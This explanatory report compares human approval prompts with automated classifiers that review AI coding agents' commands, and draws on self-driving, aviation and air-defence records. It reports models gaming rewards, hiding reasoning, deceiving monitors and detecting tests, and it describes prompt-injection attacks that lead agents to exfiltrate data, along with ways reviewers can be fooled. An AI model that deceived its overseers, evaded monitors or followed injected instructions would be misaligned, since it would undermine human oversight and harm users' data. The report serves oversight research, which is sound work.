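Anthropic and OpenAI run these tests themselves, but many of their employees doubt that the companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models, according to a November 24, 2026 Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarizes two main worries. One is that reinforcement learning can teach models to game their rewards and get around safeguards. The other is that models increasingly hide their reasoning, and that the most advanced ones have given deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors.

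This repeats Wen's result in far more capable models, with much more at stake. It is a problem for both investments, because explanations written to satisfy monitors would make both developers' training data and the trace a user reads unreliable. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully," as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

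Some of the staff think the problem can be solved, and others want training to stop. Their reports are valuable because they have seen the models, but the reports include no rates, and outsiders can't test unreleased models. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

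In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers had to improve capabilities more slowly so that prevention could keep up. On November 30, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, to work on security and alignment. Amodei still believes that safe AI is possible, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

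In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, so he disagrees mainly about more powerful ones. The tests can't settle that disagreement because they cover only existing models, and a growing number of those may detect that they are being tested.

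OpenAI has worked on both model training and tools for human oversight. According to Inc. Russia, the company said on November 18 that it had paused some training and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to bring the model up to its safety standards. It also built a system called Control Room, which lets staff monitor the computing jobs that models run inside the company and stop them quickly when something looks dangerous.

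## Human approval compared with an automated reviewer

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which people and an automated reviewer judged the same dangerous commands. The company was about to make the automated reviewer the default in Claude Code, and cited the results as a reason for the change.

### From approval prompts to auto mode

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) or access the network. Users can also write allow rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt.

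After enough approval prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. It resembles automation complacency, but the user still has to click each time, so a log of approvals can look like careful supervision.

In auto mode, a second model decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for an action:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run at once, and so do actions that the user's narrower allow rules cover.
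2. Edits inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking. If that decision is to block, the classifier reasons about the action before making a final decision. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the quick decision alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second step cut this to 0.4%. However, the second step also raised the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed, from 6.6% to 17% on a separate set of 52.

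The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text that its commands return. Those explanations therefore can't lead it to a bad decision. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, an AI's reasoning helped make its wrong verdicts persuasive to people.

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and the agent looks for a safer way to continue, so a wrong block usually leads to a retry without interrupting the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Since the August announcement, Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

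A few actions never reach the classifier. A fixed rule covers commands that would delete the user's whole home folder, and no allow rule can approve them.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also had auto mode review the same commands.

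The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89.0%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of them stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%). That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone would have stopped, and 76 more than the tester alone.

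The testers also helped least with the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Strigini and colleagues described the same overlap in errors between people and software reading X-rays.

The testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier let through 11.0%. With human review alone, the agent would have to issue dangerous commands about one-eighth as often for the same number to get through as with the classifier.

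OpenAI's work on o3's covert actions showed that training can produce gains of that size. But that test did not count dangerous shell commands, and an agent that issued fewer such commands would be safer with the classifier too.

By the same arithmetic, human approval in this form has little value. An unchecked model that issued 14% fewer dangerous commands would do about as well as the original model with these testers checking it.

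Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of the testers' decline may be a selection effect, since testers who click through quickly see more prompts and so may be overrepresented in the later group. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random.

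Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it does not explain why fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. The breaks and rotations that Mitchell and colleagues recommend might have kept the detection rate near 17%, but raising it further would have required something else.

### What users approve at work

Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every action if nearly all of them were safe.

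*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713. Fatigue cannot explain this 99% approval rate. The agent took a safer route after four of the seven refusals, and the other three reached a person.

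Users' settings are more telling. Anthropic reported that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, often one broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had pre-approved a command that launched a second copy of Codex without restrictions.

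In many sessions, then, the alternative to auto mode is no review at all. Comparing auto mode with attentive human approval would understate what those users gain from it, and the testers' 13.6% may make human supervision of coding agents look better than it is in practice.

Poor prompts are one reason people choose these settings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user allowed actions to run without prompting. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the user's files (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. The reports cover only accidents that happened, so they don't show how often users prevented one.

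People describe their own reviewing more favorably than the experiment's results suggest. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The survey and the experiment involved different people, but the gap between 48% in the survey and 13.6% in the experiment is a reason to distrust self-reports here.

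Three-quarters of the respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This habit could catch many serious errors with little effort, as long as the prompt makes clear when a command deletes something.

### Reviewing plans and reviewing actions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. One explanation is that a plan gives users something they can judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys existing designs and finds that plans and before-and-after views of a file provide the most information, while the most common prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

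However, the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. Someone who declines a plan in Claude Code can stay in planning mode and tell the agent what to change, so many rejections are probably requests to revise plans that miss the user's preference but aren't dangerous. There is also no count of the dangerous plans that users approved, which is needed to calculate a catch rate.

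Plan review also can't catch a mistake the agent makes while carrying out a good plan. Before the July deletions, a plan might have listed a temporary folder and a cleanup step, but it wouldn't have shown that the agent would set HOME to the wrong directory. Plan review is better suited to catching misunderstandings of what the user wants, and action review to catching errors in commands.

Claude Code already lets users divide the work this way. When a user approves a plan, the first option normally starts auto mode, so the user has judged the goal and the classifier checks the commands. This division seems sensible given the figures so far, but no published experiment has planted errors at both stages to measure how many get through.

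Even plan approval has a small trap like those Chapanis found in cockpits. Shift+Tab normally switches Claude Code out of planning mode, but when a plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan, according to Anthropic's documentation.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

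Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk per session. Suppose the safety systems flag 1 in 1,000 manual sessions but 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Then there would be about 6 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 in manual mode and 7 per 100,000 in auto mode, making auto mode slightly riskier. Auto mode would be safer only if its sessions were flagged less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates.

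The two groups of sessions may also have involved different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer accounts, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode routinely but checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro leaves auto mode when Claude is reviewing colleagues' code. If many users do this, the manual sessions contain more of the work in which severe harm is possible, and would look worse even if human review were just as good as the automated reviewer.

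The experiment has neither problem, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. The session records add some evidence that the classifier's advantage carries over to real work, but they can't show how large it is.

### How experienced users supervise

An agent can also be supervised without approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was the default. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

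Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions of experience. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between the user's messages. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The survey by Salerno and colleagues fits this account, since 69% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents while they work.

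The Decoder interpreted the same figures less favorably, writing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Part of the increase may also come from how the modes work, because a user in Manual mode can object by refusing a prompt, whereas a user who has switched prompts off has to interrupt.

In Anthropic's classification of 500,000 interruptions, about a third supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. So at least some interruptions are real oversight, but Anthropic does not report how many harmful actions they prevented.

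Interrupting an agent can't undo a deletion it has already finished. But on Anthropic's separate service for developers who build their own agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, by Claude's own estimate. If that estimate is roughly right, watching and interrupting could be enough for most of an agent's work, and only the irreversible actions would need a check beforehand.

Agents also stop on their own to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic trains Claude to do this and regards it as a form of oversight. However, according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode now nudges the agent to keep working without asking. The classifier may catch a dangerous command that results from a misunderstanding, but it won't alert the user when the agent is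 safely building the wrong thing.

### Whether a better prompt would close the gap

The experiment with 1,053 testers compared the classifier with one kind of human review, an ordinary permission prompt. It does not show that people with a better interface would do worse than the classifier.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested redesigned approval prompts. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks the user to approve sending that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

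Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four interfaces:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
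| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The last design quoted the user's restriction and stated, above the buttons, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organizing them added about 8 points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from a 4-point loss to a 20-point gain.

This is one of the better results for interface design because people caught more errors instead of only feeling more confident. With the best prompt, they still let through 24% of unsafe requests, about twice the classifier's 11% in Anthropic's experiment. That prompt also took twice as long to read as the ordinary one. The comparison with the classifier is rough because the two studies used different tasks.

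A more serious difference is how often people saw malicious requests. Half the requests shown to Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were malicious, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. That may be why volunteers given even the plainest prompt caught 45% of malicious requests, more than three times the testers' rate. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people kept refusing 14.2% of safe ones, they would wrongly refuse about 142 requests for each unsafe one. They would surely become less suspicious long before that, and would probably then catch fewer unsafe requests.

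Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a similar middle range. In the experiment, 113 people with no software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language. People who were asked to approve or reject each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

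For a second group, an automated reviewer let some actions run and referred the rest to the person. It referred all seven overreaching actions, but people blocked them only 53.9% of the time. Blocking everything the reviewer flagged would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required. Auto mode avoids this weakness most of the time by sending blocked actions back to the agent, but the weakness returns when repeated blocks cause it to prompt the person again.

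Some approvals in Yan's experiment were not mistakes. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few would mind. Excluding that action, people still approved about 40% of the actions the reviewer had passed to them.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach, largely because they put off most of the decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

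Better information helps automated reviewers too. When Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic misbehavior, Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A next experiment could give human testers the same facts in the prompt, keep dangerous commands rare, and measure how far the 13.6% rises. Another could hide a dangerous step in a plan. Until someone runs these experiments, the results support replacing routine approval prompts, but they don't show that spending money on better prompts would be a waste.

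### What the automated reviewer misses

Unlike real users, the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose and no private knowledge of what they wanted. This could have affected the results. The study also comes from the company that sells the classifier.

The classifier is weakest at judging what the user intended. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that the classifier missed, out of 52 real ones, and found that it had usually identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. A user who read the approval prompt would know this at once. Anthropic's engineers accept that auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully checks every action.

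The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate, partly because edits to project files skip the classifier.

OpenAI's reviewer has similar limits. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, but Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They also warn that it is no defense against a model that hides its intentions. That model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. Only better training or other kinds of monitoring would protect against such a model.

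Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that constant approval requests wear people down and that auto mode is better than relying on them. But he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions. In one attack he describes, a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a particular tool before running the tests, and the tool steals the user's data. The command looks ordinary, so neither a person nor a classifier could easily detect the attack. Willison would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

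Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Vorwerck quotes the Gusto engineer giving a reason: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." The experiment gives little support for reviewing such changes through ordinary approval prompts, although someone checking a few important actions on their own system may well do better than a tester clicking through dozens.

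A user who follows the advice by switching to Manual mode loses the classifier's check, which caught 89% of the planted commands, because the person reviews actions in its place. Reviewing the plan first and then running it in auto mode keeps both the human review and the classifier.

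## Records from cars, aircraft and air defence

Carmakers had to choose between improving human supervision and improving the machine years before coding agents existed. Their cars have since driven hundreds of millions of miles, and airlines and armed forces have used automation for much longer. Records from all three cover rare, deadly errors that a two-hour experiment cannot. But nobody assigned people to designs at random, so cause and effect are harder to establish.

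### Google's commuters

In the fall of 2012, Google thought its self-driving software was good enough for people outside the project to try. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), Google employees who volunteered drove a Lexus to the freeway, merged, settled into one lane, and turned on the self-driving feature for that part of their commute. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to pay attention all the time, and they knew they were on camera.

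The drivers liked the system, but over the following weeks they broke their promise to pay attention. One turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone with.

Google considered adding features to keep drivers engaged. It cited one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take over. At 65 mph, a car travels about 1,600 feet in 17 seconds. Much like Bainbridge's plant operators, a driver who takes over also has to understand a situation they haven't been watching. Google decided to build cars that need no human intervention, partly because they could also serve people who cannot drive.

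In this test, a promise and a camera were not enough to keep the commuters attentive. A stronger interface might have worked, but Google reported no trial of the features it had considered. It also didn't say how many people took part or how often their attention lapsed, and it published the account three years later to explain its strategy.

### Waymo's crash record

Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their number of crashes with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The counts here are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

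| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Waymo has to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, even when the damage is minor. The figures for human drivers come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

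About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

The reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers varies by city, mostly because the human crash rate does. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while human drivers had 6.71 and 2.49. The reduction was therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. An error in estimating the human rate could change a city's result considerably.

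Treating the three serious crashes as independent random events gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which would put the reduction between about 85% and 99%. This is strong evidence of fewer serious crashes overall, but three crashes are too few to estimate the effect on deaths separately.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Its president, David Harkey, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations and that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

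Waymo employs remote staff who can guide a car when its software has trouble determining how to proceed. The crash figures cover the cars and these staff together, so they don't show how well the software would do alone.

The comparison also includes human drivers who were drunk, tired or distracted. This is the right comparison for deciding whether Waymo makes a city's roads safer. We cannot use it to judge whether a driverless car is safer than an attentive person supervising a partly automated one, which was the alternative Google rejected.

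Improving the software does not always fix a fault either. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing and stop signs out. Waymo recalled the software and had updated the whole fleet by November 2025. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA later opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it. Crash figures do not count a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, and the car has no driver to stop it.

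### Tesla's recall

Tesla kept the driver, who must watch the road throughout while Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts speed. Engineers classify Autopilot as Level 2 on their scale of driving automation and Waymo's cars as Level 4, which means the cars do all the driving under certain conditions.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. About half dropped out because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. The remaining 467 involved 14 deaths and 54 injuries, and fell into three groups:

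- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where there was little grip, for example on a wet surface.
- In 111, the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering, and the car left the road.

Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten. Drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact in 82% of the incidents where investigators could identify their response.

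In the other 50 crashes, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds. An attentive driver might still have reduced the harm, but the study that Google cited suggests that a driver who first had to regain control would have been too late. In many of these crashes, the driver therefore needed to be watching already, and a loud warning when the hazard appeared would not have been enough.

The inadvertent shutoffs resemble the wartime cockpit errors. A driver who nudged the wheel hard enough turned off the automatic steering, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 such crashes NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the shutoff. Other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

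NHTSA's main conclusion was that Tesla had combined a permissive system with weak checks on the driver. Drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged. As with approval prompts, a person could give the required response without really checking. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much.

Overconfidence extended beyond ordinary customers to Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes an email he wrote after testing Autopilot in 2016. He had missed exits while "immersed in emails or calls".

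In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, almost all the Teslas with Autopilot in the United States. The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, made the automatic steering simpler to turn on and off, and added checks when the driver turned it on. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show sustained attention would eventually lose the feature. By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 cars (98.8%) had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

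### What regulators found after the fix

NHTSA closed its investigation on April 25, 2024, and on the same day opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the fix that fell within the same three groups, and mentions concerns from NHTSA's first tests of updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse that part.

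*U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes* (Krisher, 2024) reports on a letter in which investigators told Tesla they could not find a difference between the attention warnings before and after the recall. One new function slowed the car more noticeably when Autopilot disengaged, but drivers had to turn it on themselves. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, doubted that monitoring could solve the problem at all. She told Krisher that drivers can have their eyes on the road while their minds are "a million miles away".

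The 20 crashes alone are weak evidence that the fix failed. In the year or so before September 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes in the same three groups, or about 17 a month. Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall is fewer than five a month. But the later figure includes only the crashes NHTSA had identified so far, some cars did not yet have the update, and neither figure accounts for miles driven. The unchanged warnings and the optional settings are better reasons to doubt the fix.

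As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion about the recall. It has meanwhile opened other investigations into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also requires supervision. One concerns poor visibility and covers nine crashes by NHTSA's count, one of them fatal. In March 2026, the agency moved that investigation to a stage that typically precedes a possible recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

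Another investigation covers traffic violations, such as running red lights, in 2.9 million cars. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that many drivers involved in accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Monitoring drivers better would help less if the car's mistake comes too suddenly for them to correct.

### Why the two companies are not a clean comparison

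Google and Tesla differ in too many other ways for us to conclude that Google was right to remove the driver and Tesla was wrong to keep one. Waymo runs its own fleet on city streets it has mapped and decides where each car may go. Tesla sells cars to people who use Autopilot on many kinds of road, including freeways and country highways. The sensors differ too, and Waymo's cars cost far more to equip.

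The two sets of crash data also suit different questions. Waymo's comparison uses a known number of miles and a human crash rate for the same places. NHTSA examined Tesla crashes one by one and could not calculate a reliable rate. Tesla's cars largely report crashes only when an airbag or similar device fires, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in just 18% of crashes reported to police. Waymo's records include minor bumps. Comparing the raw counts would therefore favor Tesla for reasons unrelated to safety.

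Tesla's recall was also a limited test of interface design. If crashes continued at the same rate after it, these particular alerts would have failed, but a system that required more from the driver might do better. NHTSA objected to the mismatch between Autopilot and its checks on the driver, and Tesla could also have reduced that mismatch by limiting where Autopilot works.

Tesla now also operates cars without a supervising driver at the controls. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). This fits Google's reasoning, but the service is too new and small for a useful crash comparison.

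### Trained drivers who did pay attention

Waymo's own test drivers are some of the best evidence that people can supervise a machine well. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel, plus 65,000 miles with nobody there. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise:

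1. A program took the car's position, speed and sensor data at the moment of takeover, and ran the same version of the driving software from there.
2. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded path, a second model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved in response.
3. If the two still touched, Waymo counted a simulated contact and estimated how severe it would have been.

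There were 47 actual or simulated contacts. According to simulations, the operators avoided 27 of them (57%) and reduced the severity of two others, for a total of 62%. One contact involved a car with no operator. None was severe enough to suggest life-threatening injuries.

The 62% understates how well the operators did when they had a real chance to act. Sixteen contacts were rear-end collisions, and in all but one of those another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, often while it was standing still. An operator can do little about being hit from behind. Operators avoided or reduced the severity of 27 of the other 31 contacts, or 87%. In one case, a truck ran a stop sign, and the simulated Waymo braked from 44 mph to 31 mph but still hit it.

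The operators avoided about one contact per 226,000 miles, so the events they were watching for were far rarer than the errors in most laboratory studies of vigilance. However, they also took over for many other reasons, and more than 99.9% of takeovers were in situations that would not have led to contact anyway. This implies that operators took over more than 27,000 times, or at least once every 226 miles on average. These frequent takeovers may have helped keep them alert.

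Waymo also selected operators with good driving records and trained them in defensive driving, the behavior of its cars, and the effects of fatigue. It set strict rules on phone use and continually monitored operators for drowsiness. The 2012 commuters had promised to pay attention and were filmed, but they were supervising the car on their way to work. The contrast suggests that supervision works better when it is the person's whole job, although Waymo did not test which of these measures mattered.

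Schwall and colleagues warn that these results do not predict how ordinary drivers would perform. The simulations could be wrong in either direction, since another driver might have swerved in time or might have been looking away. The 62% figure measures how often a person avoided or softened a collision the software would not have avoided. It is not quite the rate at which people caught the software's errors, because nearly all the contacts also involved a mistake by someone outside the Waymo.

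This kind of oversight needs a trained employee in every car. It makes sense during testing, when engineers can also use each takeover to improve the software. For a taxi service, it would remove much of the financial reason for automating the driving.

### Airbus, Boeing and the final say

Airline pilots are also selected, trained and monitored, so aviation shows what can go wrong despite these measures. Kahn and colleagues compare Airbus's "hard" limits, which stop a pilot from maneuvering in ways that could damage the aircraft or cause loss of control, with Boeing's "soft" limits, which warn the pilot but allow an override. Claude Code has both kinds. Its fixed rule against deleting a home folder is a hard limit, and an ordinary approval prompt is a soft one.

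The two manufacturers build almost every large passenger plane flown in the Western world, and both have good safety records. The accidents are therefore weak evidence of which philosophy is better, but they show how each can fail.

Boeing's 737 Max had new software, called MCAS, meant to help prevent stalls, in which the wings lose lift. It activated when it should not have on Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. A third flight narrowly avoided a crash. Pilots could override MCAS, but Boeing had not explained it to them well. US accident investigators found that the pilots on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis.

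These crashes seriously weaken the argument that a risky machine is acceptable because people can override it. Boeing's analysis assumed a rate at which pilots would catch the failure, and the real pilots did not behave as expected. Better training or a clearer display might have saved them, as might software that did not activate wrongly.

On June 1, 2009, ice on parts of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus flying over the Atlantic, led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew's actions then put the plane into a stall. The cockpit gave a stall warning, but it came among so many other alerts that the pilots found it very hard to understand what was happening. The plane crashed into the ocean.

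Each part of the system contributed to the crash. The machine lost reliable speed data, the interface gave too many warnings at once, and the pilots had little experience with stalls because Airbus's protections normally prevent them. Kahn and colleagues report a concern that such protections had made pilots too dependent on automation. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of failure in 1983. But one crash is not enough evidence that protecting pilots from stalls causes more deaths than it prevents, and automation has made flying safer overall.

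### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, offer a closer comparison because they work in similar ways. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can guide a missile to a target. Operators can identify each target themselves, let the system identify targets but decide themselves whether to fire, or let it fire automatically unless someone stops it. The systems differed more in how the Army and the Navy told people to use them than in how they worked.

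The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic mode the default for Patriot because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found fault with the software, the displays, and the Army's rules for using the system.

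Switching to a mode that required human approval would not have been enough, because in some of the incidents Patriot was already in such a mode and an operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. Army training had emphasized rote drills over judgment, which made operators unlikely to catch errors, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged them to react fast and trust the system. One researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues concluded that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

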